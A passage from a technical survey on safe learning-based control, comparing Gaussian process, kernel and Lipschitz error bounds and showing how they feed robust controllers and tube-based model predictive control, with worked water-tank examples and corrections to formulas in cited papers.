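Researchers are still tightening the noise part of the error band. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) proves an inequality that replaces a single constant fixed in advance with a limit on the noise variance, which can be updated from earlier data. This could help when a sensor is much noisier in some states than in others.

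### Kernel bounds for noise with a hard limit

Suppose the sensor's error never exceeds a known limit e. The plausible functions are then those with ‖f‖ ≤ B that pass within e of every measurement. At each point x, the upper curve is the largest value any of these functions takes there, and the lower curve is the smallest. Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones published bounds of this type in 2020, and Scharnhorst and colleagues later computed the two curves exactly by convex optimisation. The set of functions is infinite, but the optimisation variables are only the function's values at x and at the N measured points.

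With B = 2 and e = 0.02, the range for the tank at level 0.5 runs from 0.02 to just under 0.20. With B = 2 and R = 0.02, the β band runs from −0.13 to 0.35.

These bounds have no failure probability, and the noise may have any distribution as long as the error stays within e. The sensor may even read too high every time, whereas the sub-Gaussian assumption requires noise with mean zero. The data can also expose a wrong assumption. If two readings at the same level differ by more than 0.04, no function can be within e of both.

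But a single outlier can push the true function out of the set without any such warning. Averaging doesn't help in the worst case, because a hundred identical readings might all share the same error, which still leaves an uncertainty of ±e at that point. In the single-measurement example, with e = 0.1, the hard-limit bound begins at 0.1 and may stay there, while the probabilistic band falls from 0.57 to 0.063 after 100 measurements. Hard-limit bounds therefore suit a few precise measurements better than many noisy ones.

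Lahr and colleagues (2025) limit the energy of the noise instead, meaning the sum of its squared errors. If this sum is at most Γ², then for every positive λ

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ σ(x) √( B² + Γ²/λ − yᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y ).

Unlike β, this factor contains the measured values. Data that only a function with a large norm could produce use up part of the limit B and leave less freedom elsewhere. For the tank, two errors of at most 0.02 give Γ² = 0.0008. With λ = 0.0004, the formula gives a range from 0.02 to 0.20 at level 0.5, almost the same as the exact limits, without solving an optimisation problem. Because the formula involves no probability, the engineer may try many values of λ after seeing the data and keep the narrowest band. However, the energy of ordinary sensor noise grows with every measurement, so Γ has to grow with it.

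If there is no noise, Γ is zero and the error is at most B σ(x). Jakkala and colleagues use this kind of deterministic bound to argue that a robot mapping an environment should aim for low predictive variance.

### Lipschitz envelopes

An engineer who cannot justify a kernel may still know how steep the function can be. A function has Lipschitz constant L if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L |x − x′| for all pairs of points. With errors of at most e, every measurement then limits the function everywhere:

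upper curve: the smallest of yᵢ + e + L |x − xᵢ| over all i

lower curve: the largest of yᵢ − e − L |x − xᵢ| over all i

Control engineers call this approach set-membership estimation. A related method, kinky inference, uses the midpoint between the two curves as the prediction. The name suits the curves, which consist of straight pieces that meet in kinks.

Take L = 1 and e = 0.02 for the tank. At level 0.5, the measurement at 0.4 gives an upper limit of 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.17, and the one at 0.6 gives 0.15 + 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.27. The upper curve takes the smaller value, 0.17. The lower limits are −0.07 and 0.03, and the lower curve takes the larger, 0.03. So g(0.5) lies between 0.03 and 0.17, and kinky inference predicts the midpoint, 0.10.

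For a fair comparison with the kernel methods, we use L = 2, the slope limit that B = 2 implies. The range is then −0.07 to 0.27. This is necessarily wider than the kernel range for the same noise, because the norm limit implies the slope limit and restricts the function further.

The main advantage of the weaker assumption is that it allows functions that a norm limit rules out. Suppose the tank has a crack at level 0.5, so that water leaks only above that level, and leaks faster as the level rises. The function then has a kink at 0.5. Its norm under the squared exponential kernel is infinite, so no B is large enough, but its Lipschitz constant is finite. Fiedler and colleagues built a safe optimisation algorithm whose safety relies on a Lipschitz constant instead of a norm limit. On several classes of test functions, it also performed better than the state-of-the-art algorithm they compared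 it with.

The drawback of the Lipschitz envelope is that it needs a lot of data. It widens in proportion to the distance from the nearest measurements, however smooth the function is. Ten evenly spaced measurements are enough for a curve, but a system with six variables would need a million for the same spacing. Srinivas and colleagues note that in bandit problems, guarantees based only on Lipschitz continuity become much weaker as the number of dimensions grows, while those for the squared exponential kernel weaken far less.

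### Bayesian uniform bounds

In the Bayesian reading, the function is a random draw from the Gaussian process and the noise is normal with variance λ. Given the data, f(x) then has a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), and the probability that it lies more than c standard deviations from the mean is at most exp(−c²/2). To cover a grid of M points, Srinivas and colleagues add up the risks. For one fixed data set this gives the scaling factor

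√( 2 ln(M/δ) ).

With 1,000 water levels and δ = 0.01, the factor is 4.80. A grid of a million levels would raise it only to 6.07.

A 2019 result by Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche extends the error band across the gaps in the grid by adding a margin for how far the function, the mean and the standard deviation can change between neighbouring grid points. The margin requires a limit on the function's slope, which the engineer can derive from the prior itself. For the tank, the margin adds only a few thousandths, and the range at level 0.5 is about −0.08 to 0.30.

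The formula contains neither B nor R, which removes the constant that is hardest to justify. But the prior has to be right in a stronger sense, because the Bayesian theorem assumes that s and ℓ describe how such functions really vary and that λ is the real noise variance, whereas a frequentist theorem assumes that the function lies within the norm limit.

Even this band may be wider than some uses require. In optimisation experiments on synthetic functions, Srinivas and colleagues got better results after dividing their squared scaling factor by 5, which makes the band less than half as wide. This doesn't justify a narrower band for safety, because a search for high values can recover if the band occasionally misses the true value, whereas a controller relying on the band could let a tank overflow.

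### The methods compared

Dubied and colleagues note that their controller can work with any band that encloses the function with the required probability. An engineer can therefore choose the method based on what is known about the system and the sensor. The table gives the range for g(0.5) from the same two measurements and the most the pump can add without risking an overflow for any value in that range. It uses B = 2, L = 2, δ = 0.01 and a noise size of 0.02.

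| Method | Required in advance | Result | Range for g(0.5) | Largest pump input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process band with β | Kernel, B, R, δ; zero-mean noise | Band that holds everywhere and for every sample size with probability at least 1 − δ | −0.13 to 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Kernel bound, hard noise limit | Kernel, B, largest error e | Band that holds with certainty if the assumptions are true | 0.02 to 0.20 | 0.30 |
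| Kernel bound, limited noise energy | Kernel, B, Γ | Band that holds with certainty if the assumptions are true | 0.02 to 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Lipschitz envelope | L, largest error e | Band that holds with certainty if the assumptions are true, made of straight pieces in one dimension | −0.07 to 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Bayesian uniform bound | Full prior, noise variance, δ; normal noise | Band that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over random functions and noise | −0.08 to 0.30 | 0.20 |

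## Designing one fixed controller for every system in the band

The simplest way to use an error band is to design one controller before operation starts and never change it. The heavy computation then happens once, and the controller may need only a few multiplications per step. But it has to work for every function inside the band. Standard robust-control software cannot take an arbitrary pair of curves as input, so the engineer first isolates the unknown function from the rest of the system and then describes it in a simpler form.

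### Pulling out the unknown part

Suppose the engineer has found the pump setting that holds the tank at a target level of 0.5. Let e be the deviation from this target, u the change from that pump setting, and φ(e) the amount by which the net inflow differs from its value at the target. The deviation one minute later is

e + u + φ(e).

Only φ is unknown, so the engineer can draw the system as a loop in which a known part sends a signal q into a block and the block returns p = φ(q). In the tank, q is the deviation e. If the known part is linear, the loop is a linear fractional representation. Fiedler and colleagues recommend this form because the block can hold several unknowns side by side, such as a learned curve, a varying parameter and fast dynamics that the model leaves out.

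The separation also reduces the data needed. A plant may have dozens of states, but if the unknown curve depends on a single signal, the engineer only has to learn a function of one variable.

### From a band to two straight lines

A curve φ lies in the sector from a to b if

a x² ≤ x φ(x) ≤ b x²

for every x. In a plot, the curve then stays between two lines through the origin with slopes a and b. To find the narrowest sector that encloses an error band, the engineer divides both edges of the band by x at every x other than zero, and takes the smallest and the largest result.

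Say the band for the tank runs from −0.04 to 0.16 at a deviation of 0.4, which gives slopes of −0.1 and 0.4. At a deviation of −0.2 it runs from −0.06 to 0.04, which gives slopes of 0.3 and −0.2. If no other point gives a more extreme slope, the sector runs from −0.2 to 0.4.

The division causes trouble near zero. If the band still has a half-width of 0.01 at x = 0.001, the slopes there reach ±10 and the sector is useless. Fiedler and colleagues avoid this by using the knowledge that φ(0) = 0. They replace the kernel k with

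k₀(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − k(x, 0) k(x′, 0) / k(0, 0),

which has the same effect as adding a noise-free measurement of zero at x = 0. With a smooth kernel, the band then narrows in proportion to the distance from zero, and the slopes stay finite. On a computer, the engineer evaluates the slopes on a fine grid and adds a margin for the gaps.

A sector keeps very little of what the data revealed. It admits every curve between the two lines, and even a slope that jumps between −0.2 and 0.4 from one minute to the next. Designers accept this loss to make the computation easier. Martin, Schön and Allgöwer (2023), in *Guarantees for data-driven control of nonlinear systems using semidefinite programming*, point out that a Gaussian process model can be precise but strongly nonlinear, which makes designing a controller directly on it a nonconvex problem. A solver may then stop at a poor solution or miss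 one that exists. With a sector, much of the work becomes convex, and any local optimum of a convex problem is also global.

### From two lines to a quadratic constraint

The tank's controller can be designed by hand. Let the controller be u = −c e, where the engineer chooses the gain c, and let θ be the slope φ(e)/e. The next deviation is then (1 − c + θ) e. With θ between −0.2 and 0.4, the best gain is 1.1, and each minute the deviation shrinks to at most 0.3 of its previous size. If the engineer knew only that θ lies between −0.9 and 0.9, the best gain would be 1 and the guaranteed factor 0.9. Reducing a deviation to less than a tenth of its original size would then take up to 22 minutes instead of two.

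Systems with many states need a method that a computer can carry out. The sector condition is equivalent to

(p − a q)(b q − p) ≥ 0,

a quadratic inequality that involves only the signals entering and leaving the block. In the tank with c = 1.1, the next deviation is e⁺ = −0.1e + p, and multiplying out gives

(e⁺)² − e² + (p + 0.2e)(0.4e − p) = −0.91 e².

The product of the two brackets is never negative, so (e⁺)² is at most 0.09 e². Therefore |e⁺| is at most 0.3 |e|, the same factor as before, and the calculation does not depend on the shape of φ.

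For a larger system, e² becomes a quadratic function of the whole state, and the sector term gets an adjustable weight called a multiplier. The software searches for a function and a multiplier that make the sum negative. This requires a certain matrix, whose entries depend linearly on the unknown numbers, to be negative definite. Optimisation under such conditions is called semidefinite programming. Martin and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that solvers need 5 to 50 iterations, each about as hard as a least-squares problem of the same size.

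If the block contains two curves, the multiplier can cover both together, and checking the four combinations of their extreme slopes is enough. The method also requires each sector to include the slope zero. If the learned slopes ran from 0.1 to 0.5, the engineer could move a slope of 0.3 into the known part and leave −0.2 to 0.2 in the block.

### Alternating between analysis and synthesis

All this tests a given controller. If the controller is unknown as well, its parameters multiply the other unknowns and the problem is no longer convex. Fiedler and colleagues use an existing procedure that alternates between two problems that are convex on their own:

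1. Leave out the unknown block and compute a standard optimal controller for the known part.
2. Analysis: keep the controller fixed and search for the multiplier that proves the lowest performance level for the whole sector.
3. Build the multiplier into the plant model, as an extra signal that the next controller has to keep small.
4. Synthesis: keep the multiplier fixed and compute a new controller for the extended model.
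5. Return to step 2, and stop when the level no longer improves much.

The alternation may not reach the best possible controller. This reduces performance but does not invalidate the theorem's guarantee for the true system, because the guaranteed level comes from analysing the final controller.

### The distillation column in detail

The simulated column has two inputs and two outputs. Its known part is a matrix of four gains, 87.8, −86.4, 108.2 and −109.6, combined with a slow lag with a time constant of 75. The column responds about 140 times as strongly to some combinations of the two inputs as to others, so a small unknown effect in the wrong direction can make control much worse. The performance level measures how accurately the outputs track slow reference signals, with a penalty for fast control action.

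The researchers drew 50 random inputs between −1 and 1, evaluated the unknown curve at each one, and added normal noise with variance 0.05. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.22, while the curve never exceeds 0.36. They set δ to 0.001 and ran 20 iterations of the design procedure.

Fifty measurements, with noise nearly as large as the signal, narrowed the sector to less than half its assumed width. Replacing the assumed sector with the learned one lowered the performance level by about 70 per cent, from 10.56 to 3.16 (table in the introduction).

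The researchers then repeated the learning step 50 times for each of five larger data sets, from 100 to 300 points. The sectors narrowed as the data grew, and the performance level improved further. To compare performance, however, the researchers ran the design on the average of the 50 sectors, which has no failure probability of its own. The result therefore shows a trend but does not provide a guarantee for any one data set.

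The test was also favourable to the method, because the researchers generated the curve from the same kernel they used for learning and gave the regression the true noise level. Their B of 5.21 was twice the true norm, but someone with a real column could not tell whether their B was twice the true norm or half of it.

The scaling factor needs attention too. For λ of at most 1, the column paper prints

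β = B + 2R √( ln det(K + I) − 2 ln δ ),

which can be too small. Suppose the true function is zero everywhere and B is close to zero. With k(x, x) = 1, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01, δ = 0.01 and one measurement, the printed formula gives a half-width of 0.063 at the measured point. Normal noise of that size makes the band miss the truth in more than half of all repetitions, when the limit is 1 per cent. In the column example, the determinant formula from the previous section makes the noise part of β at least 2.2 times as large as the printed one. The band may well have contained the curve anyway, because B was generous. But if the experiment used the printed formula, the stated probability of 0.999 doesn't follow from the theory, and anyone who repeats the design should use the larger factor.

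### Other forms that the software accepts

A sector suits an unknown curve in one variable. For functions of several variables, the survey by Martin and colleagues describes polynomial models. To prove that a polynomial is never negative, the software searches for a way to write it as a sum of squares, and this search is again a semidefinite program. *Gaussian inference for data-driven state-feedback design of nonlinear systems* (2022) applies this to a Taylor polynomial learned from data. One sum-of-squares condition yields a fixed controller that makes a known equilibrium globally stable. A single Taylor polynomial can be very uncertain far from its centre, so the paper also gives a version that holds only locally.

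The sum-of-squares test can fail even if the polynomial is never negative, and the matrix it uses grows quickly with the number of variables. For a polynomial of degree 6, the matrix has 35 rows with four variables, 286 with ten and 1,771 with twenty.

Another approach uses the learned function inside the controller. In the tank, the pump could subtract the predicted value of φ, leaving only the prediction error. This idea is known as feedback linearisation, and *Controller for Incremental Input-to-State Practical Stabilization of Partially Unknown systems* (2025) builds on it with a Gaussian process model and its error bounds. The controller must also keep the state inside the region where the model is defined.

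### Checking an energy function over the band

The other main approach uses a Lyapunov function v instead of sectors. This function assigns each state a number, a kind of energy, that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. Any positive number m defines a set of states where v is at most m. If v falls at every step from every state in the set except the target, a system that starts in the set stays there and eventually reaches the target. Control engineers call such a set a region of attraction.

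If the next state is uncertain, so is its energy. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, bound it by

v(predicted next state) + L_v β σ,

where L_v is the largest rate at which v can change. They write the system as a known model plus an unknown error and learn the error from data. The controller passes at a state if this upper bound is lower than the present energy. A computer can test only finitely many states, so it has to demand a larger drop at each grid point. The extra margin is the grid spacing τ times

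L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v,

where L_f and L_π limit how fast the system and the controller can change.

In the tank, take v = e², with the gain of 1.1 and the band from the sector example. At a deviation of 0.4, the energy is 0.16 and the predicted next deviation is 0.02 ± 0.10. L_v is 1 for deviations up to 0.5, so the upper bound on the next energy is about 0.10. If L_f is 1.4, τ is multiplied by 3.94. With τ = 0.01, the bound must be below 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12, so the controller passes. With τ = 0.02, the limit falls to 0.08 and the same controller fails on the same data.

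For deviations below 0.2, the energy is smaller than the margin at τ = 0.01, so no controller could pass. A finer grid shrinks this region but never eliminates it. Near the target, the method therefore relies on a starting controller that the engineer already knows is safe there.

Berkenkamp and colleagues turn this test into a learning procedure. The algorithm improves the controller, finds the largest m for which every grid point passes, and collects the next measurement at the most uncertain point from which the system will not leave that region. Finding the best controller exactly is intractable, so they approximate it. This can make a controller worse but not unsafe, because the algorithm tests each controller afterwards. The engineer can stop at any stage and keep the latest controller that passed.

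The algorithm was tested on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover from large angles. The known model used too low a mass and left out friction, and the controller was a small neural network. After 50 measurements, the region that the algorithm certified had grown and lay inside the true safe region. Control had improved greatly, and the pendulum never fell.

The researchers considered the band that the theory calls for too cautious, so they fixed β at 2 in the experiment. They acknowledge that the energy condition then holds with high probability at each state separately, rather than at all states together. The theorem about the region requires the condition to hold at all states together, so the pendulum run is evidence that the method can work, but the guarantee does not cover it. The theory also covers only systems without random disturbances. Grid size limits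 the method as well, since 100 points per state variable means 10,000 points for a pendulum with two variables and a trillion for a system with six.

For small systems, the energy test has the advantage over a sector of certifying a set of states that the system will not leave. The sector design for the column needs a separate proof that the signals stay in the learned range.

*Towards Robust Data-Driven Control Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems with Actuation Uncertainty* (Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues, 2020) imposes a similar condition without a grid. At each state, a convex optimisation finds an input that makes the energy fall fast enough under all dynamics consistent with the data and known Lipschitz constants. The uncertainty includes the effect of the input itself, which many methods assume is known, so the choice of past inputs also matters. If the pump ran at the same setting in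 every experiment, the data give little information about the effect of a different setting, however many levels the engineer measured.

### Weighting systems by their probability

All these designs treat an unlikely system in the uncertainty set the same as a likely one. Suppose φ(e)/e is 0 in 99 of 100 tanks and 1.5 in the remaining one. The worst-case gain of 1.75 shrinks the deviation to 75 per cent of its size each minute in every tank. A gain of 1 removes the deviation in one minute in 99 tanks, but in the remaining tank the deviation grows by half every minute.

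von Rohr and colleagues make this trade deliberately. The derivatives of a Gaussian process are also normally distributed, so linearising the learned model gives a probability distribution over linear systems, from which they draw their samples. Some systems in a full normal distribution are unstable under any given controller, and each of them has infinite cost. The researchers therefore cut off the unlikely tail before they draw the samples and minimise the average cost.

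They compared the weighted design with a worst-case design and a best-fit design on the three heat sources from the introduction, at several levels of uncertainty. For each level they drew 10,000 systems from the full distribution. The weighted design produced a controller at levels of uncertainty where the worst-case design had no solution, and its expected cost was lower at every level. It left up to 0.3 per cent of the sampled systems unstable. The best-fit controller stabilised 95 per cent of the systems only when the uncertainty was very low.

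The final test needs many more fresh samples than the paper states. The paper's formula for the number of samples divides by the allowed error ε, but the inequality in the proof requires dividing by ε². With the paper's settings, an allowed error of 0.01 and a confidence of 0.999, the printed formula gives 346 samples and the correct one gives 34,539. Testing a sample takes little computation, so the mistake is easy to fix.

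Which design is preferable depends partly on the amount of data. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with one state that grows by a factor of 1.05 per step. A model fitted to data estimates this factor as 1.01. The optimal controller for that estimate subtracts 0.0424 of the state at each step, which leaves the true system unstable, with a growth factor of 1.0076. If the engineer knows only that the factor lies between 0.92 and 1.10, the controller designed for 1.10 subtracts 0.195 of the state at each step and stabilises every system in that range.

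Robust control loses its advantage over best-fit control as the amount of data grows. Fujinami and colleagues prove that the extra cost of robust control falls in inverse proportion to the number of experiments, which improves on the square-root rate of Dean and colleagues. Best-fit control and averaging over sampled models have the same rate with a smaller constant in the bound. It is still a conjecture that robust control needs the larger constant, but simulations of the three heat sources agree with it. Across 500 repetitions, robust control and averaging stabilised the system with fewer experiments than best-fit control. With more experiments, averaging caught up with best-fit control while robust control lagged behind.

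The choice of design also depends on how serious a failure would be and who would bear the consequences. Like the Bayesian interval, the weighted design suits a manufacturer with many similar machines and a well-tested prior, provided that an automatic shutdown stops the few that are unstable. Von Rohr and colleagues warn that performance depends critically on the prior when there is little data. The worst-case design is safer for a single machine that must not fail, or when nobody has tested the prior.

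## Planning ahead with a learned model

Model predictive control chooses each input when the situation arises, whereas a fixed controller follows one rule that the engineer must make safe for every situation. At every step, the controller predicts the next N steps (the horizon) and searches for the lowest-cost sequence of inputs that keeps every predicted state within its limits. It applies only the first input before it searches again.

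Because the limits are part of the search, the controller can keep the tank's level close to the rim when the net inflow is well known, and lower when the inflow is less certain.

A plan also needs a safe ending. Suppose a car is driving at 20 metres per second towards a wall 45 metres away and needs 40 metres to stop. A two-second plan would allow the car to continue at full speed, because it would travel only 40 metres in that time. But half a second later the wall is 35 metres away and a crash is unavoidable. Engineers therefore usually require the plan to end in a terminal set, a region in which a known backup controller can keep the system safe forever. For the car, this set contains the states in which it is stationary in front of the wall.

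### Carrying errors through the plan

An error band bounds the error of a one-step prediction from a known state. After the first step the state is uncertain, so the second prediction starts from a range of states and adds its own error. The planner therefore has to compute a tube, a region around the plan that contains every path the real system could take.

For the tank, let z be the planned level, v the planned pump input, and r the largest possible distance between the real level x and z. Suppose the slope of g lies between −0.4 and 0.4, and the band extends 0.05 to either side of the prediction. If the pump carries out the plan without looking at the level, three errors add up over the next minute: the present distance, which is at most r, the difference between g(x) and g(z), which is at most 0.4r, and the prediction error at z, which is at most 0.05. So

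next r = 1.4 r + 0.05.

If the pump instead adds v − (x − z), it cancels the present distance, and

next r = 0.4 r + 0.05.

The controller measures the current level, so r starts at zero.

| Value of r after | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without correction | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 3.49 |
| With correction | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Without correction, after five minutes the tube is wider than the tank is deep, so no five-minute plan can satisfy the limits. Replanning every minute doesn't solve this, because each search has to find a complete plan that is predicted to be safe. The prediction therefore has to include the corrections the pump will make later, and the plan must leave the pump about 0.08 of spare capacity in each direction to make them.

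### Boxes, balls and ellipsoids

With several state variables, the tube also needs a shape that a computer can store, and a poorly chosen shape makes the tube grow even when the real errors shrink. For example, suppose a system with two state variables rotates its state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10 per cent at every step. After ten steps, any error is 35 per cent of its original size. If the planner encloses the possible states in an upright box, it has to draw a new upright box around a tilted one at every step. The box therefore grows by 27 per cent per step and reaches 11 times its original width after ten steps.

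Balls have a similar problem. Suppose that at each step the first state becomes half of itself plus twice the second, and the second state halves. Errors may grow at first, but after ten steps they are below 4 per cent of their original size. The ball must be large enough for the worst direction at every step, so its radius more than doubles each time and is about 1,800 times as large after ten steps. Dubied and colleagues criticise two recent controllers, one using boxes and one using balls, because such sets often grow exponentially even for stable linear systems.

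An ellipsoid can stretch and turn with the system. A linear system turns one ellipsoid exactly into another, so no enclosing step is necessary. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, use this property for nonlinear systems, extending a method they had published in 2018. They split the system into a known model h and an unknown error g, and compute each new ellipsoid as follows:

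1. Replace h with its linear approximation at the centre of the current ellipsoid, and map the ellipsoid exactly.
2. For each state, add up the errors that this leaves out:

   d = βσ + L_g l + ½ L_h l².

Here l is the distance from the centre to the farthest point of the ellipsoid, L_g is the largest slope of g, and L_h limits how fast the slope of h can change. The term βσ is the half-width of the error band at the centre. The method then encloses the resulting box of errors in a second ellipsoid. Finally, it encloses the sum of the two ellipsoids in a third, because the sum is generally not an ellipsoid.

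The formula printed for the third step needs a correction. By the paper's definition of an ellipsoid, a box with half-widths b in p dimensions fits inside an ellipsoid whose matrix has diagonal entries p b², but the paper prints √p b. With the printed formula in one dimension, an error of 4 gives an interval of ±2, which is unsafe, and an error of 0.04 gives ±0.2, which is safe but five times too wide.

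The l² term in the second step is the main weakness, because it makes a large ellipsoid grow faster than a small one. Take a single state for which the linear effects multiply l by 0.9, and let βσ be 0.05 and L_h be 1. Then

next l = 0.9 l + 0.05 + 0.5 l².

Starting from zero, l reaches 0.24 after five steps, 0.67 after ten and 9.4 after fifteen. Without the last term, it would never exceed 0.5. More data can help by reducing βσ. If βσ were 0.004, l would settle at about 0.055. The method therefore works best with short horizons or a band that is already narrow.

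The paper's second version also linearises the learned function. This may give smaller ellipsoids, and it replaces the unknown slope L_g with constants that the engineer can calculate from the learned mean and standard deviation. Both versions include feedback that pulls the state towards the centre, with a strength that the engineer fixes beforehand.

### When the search finds no plan

Koller and colleagues do not prove recursive feasibility, so their algorithm keeps the last successful plan in case a later search fails. If one does, the controller carries out the remaining inputs of that plan, which lead into the terminal set, where the backup controller takes over. Planning resumes as soon as a search succeeds. If the system starts in the terminal set, this procedure keeps it within its limits at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as the error band holds with that probability.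 The theorem assumes that there are no random disturbances and that the planner has the exact current state.

The guarantee covers safety but not progress. If the controller's searches keep failing, it keeps using its backup controller and never finishes the task. Even when every search succeeds, a separate safety check can block progress. Koller and colleagues give an example in which the state is a whole number that must not be negative, and the controller can add −1, 0 or 1. From 0, moving to −1 would bring the largest reward, moving to 1 would bring a smaller one, and staying at 0 would bring none. A planner that ignores the limit chooses to add −1. If a safety check replaces this with the closest permitted input, which is 0, the system stays at 0 forever, even though adding 1 would have been safe and earned a reward.

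To avoid this, the controller optimises two plans together. The first is a short safety plan with guaranteed ellipsoids and a safe ending. The second, a performance plan, can look further ahead and predicts the cost with a less cautious, probabilistic model. Both plans must start with the same input, so the controller chooses the best first move from which it can still return to safety. In tests on an inverted pendulum and on a pole balanced on a cart, the safety plan proved important for avoiding crashes and the performance plan for solving the task.

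### A separate model for every step ahead

If a system has no random disturbances, its state ten steps from now is a fixed function of the current state and the next ten inputs. An engineer can learn this function directly, without carrying errors forward from step to step. *KPC* (Maddalena, Scharnhorst and colleagues, 2020) builds Kernel Predictive Control on this idea. The method learns a separate model for the state after each number of steps from 1 to N. Each model has its own error bound, based on a limit on the function norm and a hard limit on the measurement noise. The bounds are boxes, but they don't grow the way propagated boxes do, because the planner never computes one from another.

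A ten-step model needs more data than a one-step model, and a different kind of data. For the tank, the one-step model depends on the level and one pump input, while the ten-step model depends on the level and ten inputs. Testing every combination of just three values for each of these 11 variables would take 177,147 experiments, each ten minutes long. The engineer also needs a norm limit for each model, and a limit for the one-step function does not directly provide the others.

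Kernel Predictive Control does not guarantee recursive feasibility either. Any plan it finds will lead the real system safely into the terminal set if the controller carries it out in full, but a later search may fail. Maddalena and colleagues make failure less likely by reusing old predictions. Suppose the one-step model predicts a level between 0.84 and 1.03 for a certain pump input. The input looks unsafe because the rim is at 1. Starting from the level one minute earlier and using the same inputs, the two-step model might predict a level between 0.78 and 0.98. Both ranges contain the true level, so it must lie between 0.84 and 0.98, which means the input is safe.

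*Data-driven Kernel-based Predictive Control with Stability and Robustness Guarantees* (2026) also uses a multi-step predictor, built directly from recorded inputs and outputs. According to the paper, kernel and neural-network methods of this type had performed well in tests but generally lacked guarantees of recursive feasibility or stability.

### Following sampled functions

A planner can use sampling instead of computing shapes that enclose the possible states. It draws many complete functions from the Gaussian process, simulates the plan with each one, and requires all the simulated paths to stay within the limits. The paths spread only as far as the sampled systems would, so the tube of predicted states is not artificially widened.

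However, the real level can exceed every level simulated from a finite number of samples. In the Bayesian interpretation, the true function is one more draw from the same distribution as the samples. If the plan is chosen in advance, the real level at a given step therefore has a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding all of 99 simulated levels. To keep the total risk over 50 steps to at most 1 per cent by adding up the risks at each step, the planner would need 4,999 samples. This calculation no longer holds if the planner optimises the plan on the same samples, because the planner is then more likely to choose a plan that only happens to look safe on them.

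Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues developed a controller of this type in *Finite-sample-based reachability for safe control with Gaussian process dynamics* (2025). Dubied and colleagues, three of whom also worked on that paper, say the controller cannot ensure recursive feasibility when the model changes during operation.

### A tube described by one number

Dubied and colleagues do most of the work before operation. They search for a feedback rule and a distance measure, called a contraction metric, under which any two paths of the system approach each other at a rate of at least ρ. The tube consists of all states within a distance r of the planned state, so the planner has to predict only r. With six state variables, an ellipsoid would need 21 numbers for its shape at every step.

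The tube size obeys

dr/dt = −(ρ − L) r + G w + E.

L measures how strongly the slope of the unknown function can push two paths apart. The half-width of the error band at the planned state is w, and G converts it into the chosen distance. E accounts for disturbances of limited size. Dubied and colleagues use δ for the tube size, not the failure probability.

Suppose ρ = 1, L = 0.4, G w = 0.05 and E = 0.01. The tube grows until 0.6 r equals 0.06, so it settles at r = 0.1 however long the horizon is. If L is 1, the first term vanishes and r grows by 0.06 per second without limit, reaching 0.45 after 7.5 seconds. If L is 1.4, r grows exponentially and reaches 2.9 in the same time.

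The tube's half-width w depends on the planned route. A route through well-measured states keeps the tube narrow. If ρ is larger than L, a short crossing of an unknown region widens it only temporarily. The optimisation therefore trades off taking a detour against keeping the extra distance from the limits that the direct route requires.

The equation appears to count the slope of the unknown function twice. Suppose a single state changes at the rate u + g(x), plus a small disturbance, where the slope of g lies between −0.4 and 0.4 and the feedback pulls the state back with strength 1.4. The paper's condition on ρ already allows for every possible slope, so ρ is 1.4 − 0.4 = 1. The tube equation then subtracts L = 0.4 again. A direct calculation gives a tube that settles at 0.06, whereas the equation gives 0.1. The larger tube is safe, but it leaves the planner less room.

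The method requires a suitable distance and feedback rule, which the engineer searches for by solving a semidefinite program like those for fixed controllers. For some nonlinear systems, this program has no solution. The engineer also needs bounds on the slope of the unknown function before solving the program.

As long as the model stays the same, recursive feasibility follows from how the tube is built. After one step, the controller can reuse the old plan's remaining inputs and add one that holds the system at the target. The measured state lies inside the old tube, so the new tube starts no larger than the old one at that moment. Both tubes follow the same equation, so the new one stays inside the old one and satisfies the same limits. The controller therefore always has at least one permitted plan, and the search can only improve on it.

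### Why new data can remove a permitted plan

This argument can fail when the controller learns during operation. Suppose the band for g at level 0.5 runs from −0.1 to 0.3, with a prediction of 0.1. The plan is to add 0.2 at this level, which could raise the water exactly to the rim. New measurements then give a band from 0.05 to 0.35, with a prediction of 0.2. The new band is narrower, but its upper edge is higher, so the same input could now raise the level to 1.05, above the rim. If 0.2 is the lowest setting of the pump, the controller has no permitted plan left.

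Intersecting the two bands, which adds no risk, leaves the range from 0.05 to 0.3 and brings the highest possible level back to 1.

Intersection alone isn't enough, because the tube is symmetric about the predicted path. If the controller predicts with the new mean, 0.2, the tube has to extend 0.15 downwards to reach 0.05. It also extends 0.15 upwards, to 0.35, which again rules out the plan. Dubied and colleagues therefore let the optimisation mix the means of successive models. One quarter of the old mean plus three quarters of the new one gives 0.175. A tube of ±0.125 around this value covers exactly the range from 0.05 to 0.3.

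The controller can also give the old mean a weight of one and the new mean a weight of zero. This reproduces the predicted path of the old plan, and the intersected band is nowhere wider than before. The rest of the old plan therefore remains permitted after every update. With probability at least 1 − δ, the planning problem always has a solution and the system stays within its limits at all times. The planned path converges to the target, and the real system stays within the tube around it. These guarantees require that the first planning problem has a solution.

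Earlier Gaussian process controllers either gave no such guarantee for online updates or accepted a new model only after checking that a plan still existed. That check is simpler, but it can reject useful data. Mixing the means uses all new data, but the controller must store and evaluate several models. It can drop an old model that has zero weight and does not determine the edge of the band anywhere on the current plan. The theorem also requires each data set to contain the previous one, so the controller can stop adding measurements when its memory is full but cannot replace old ones.

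### The simulated quadrotor

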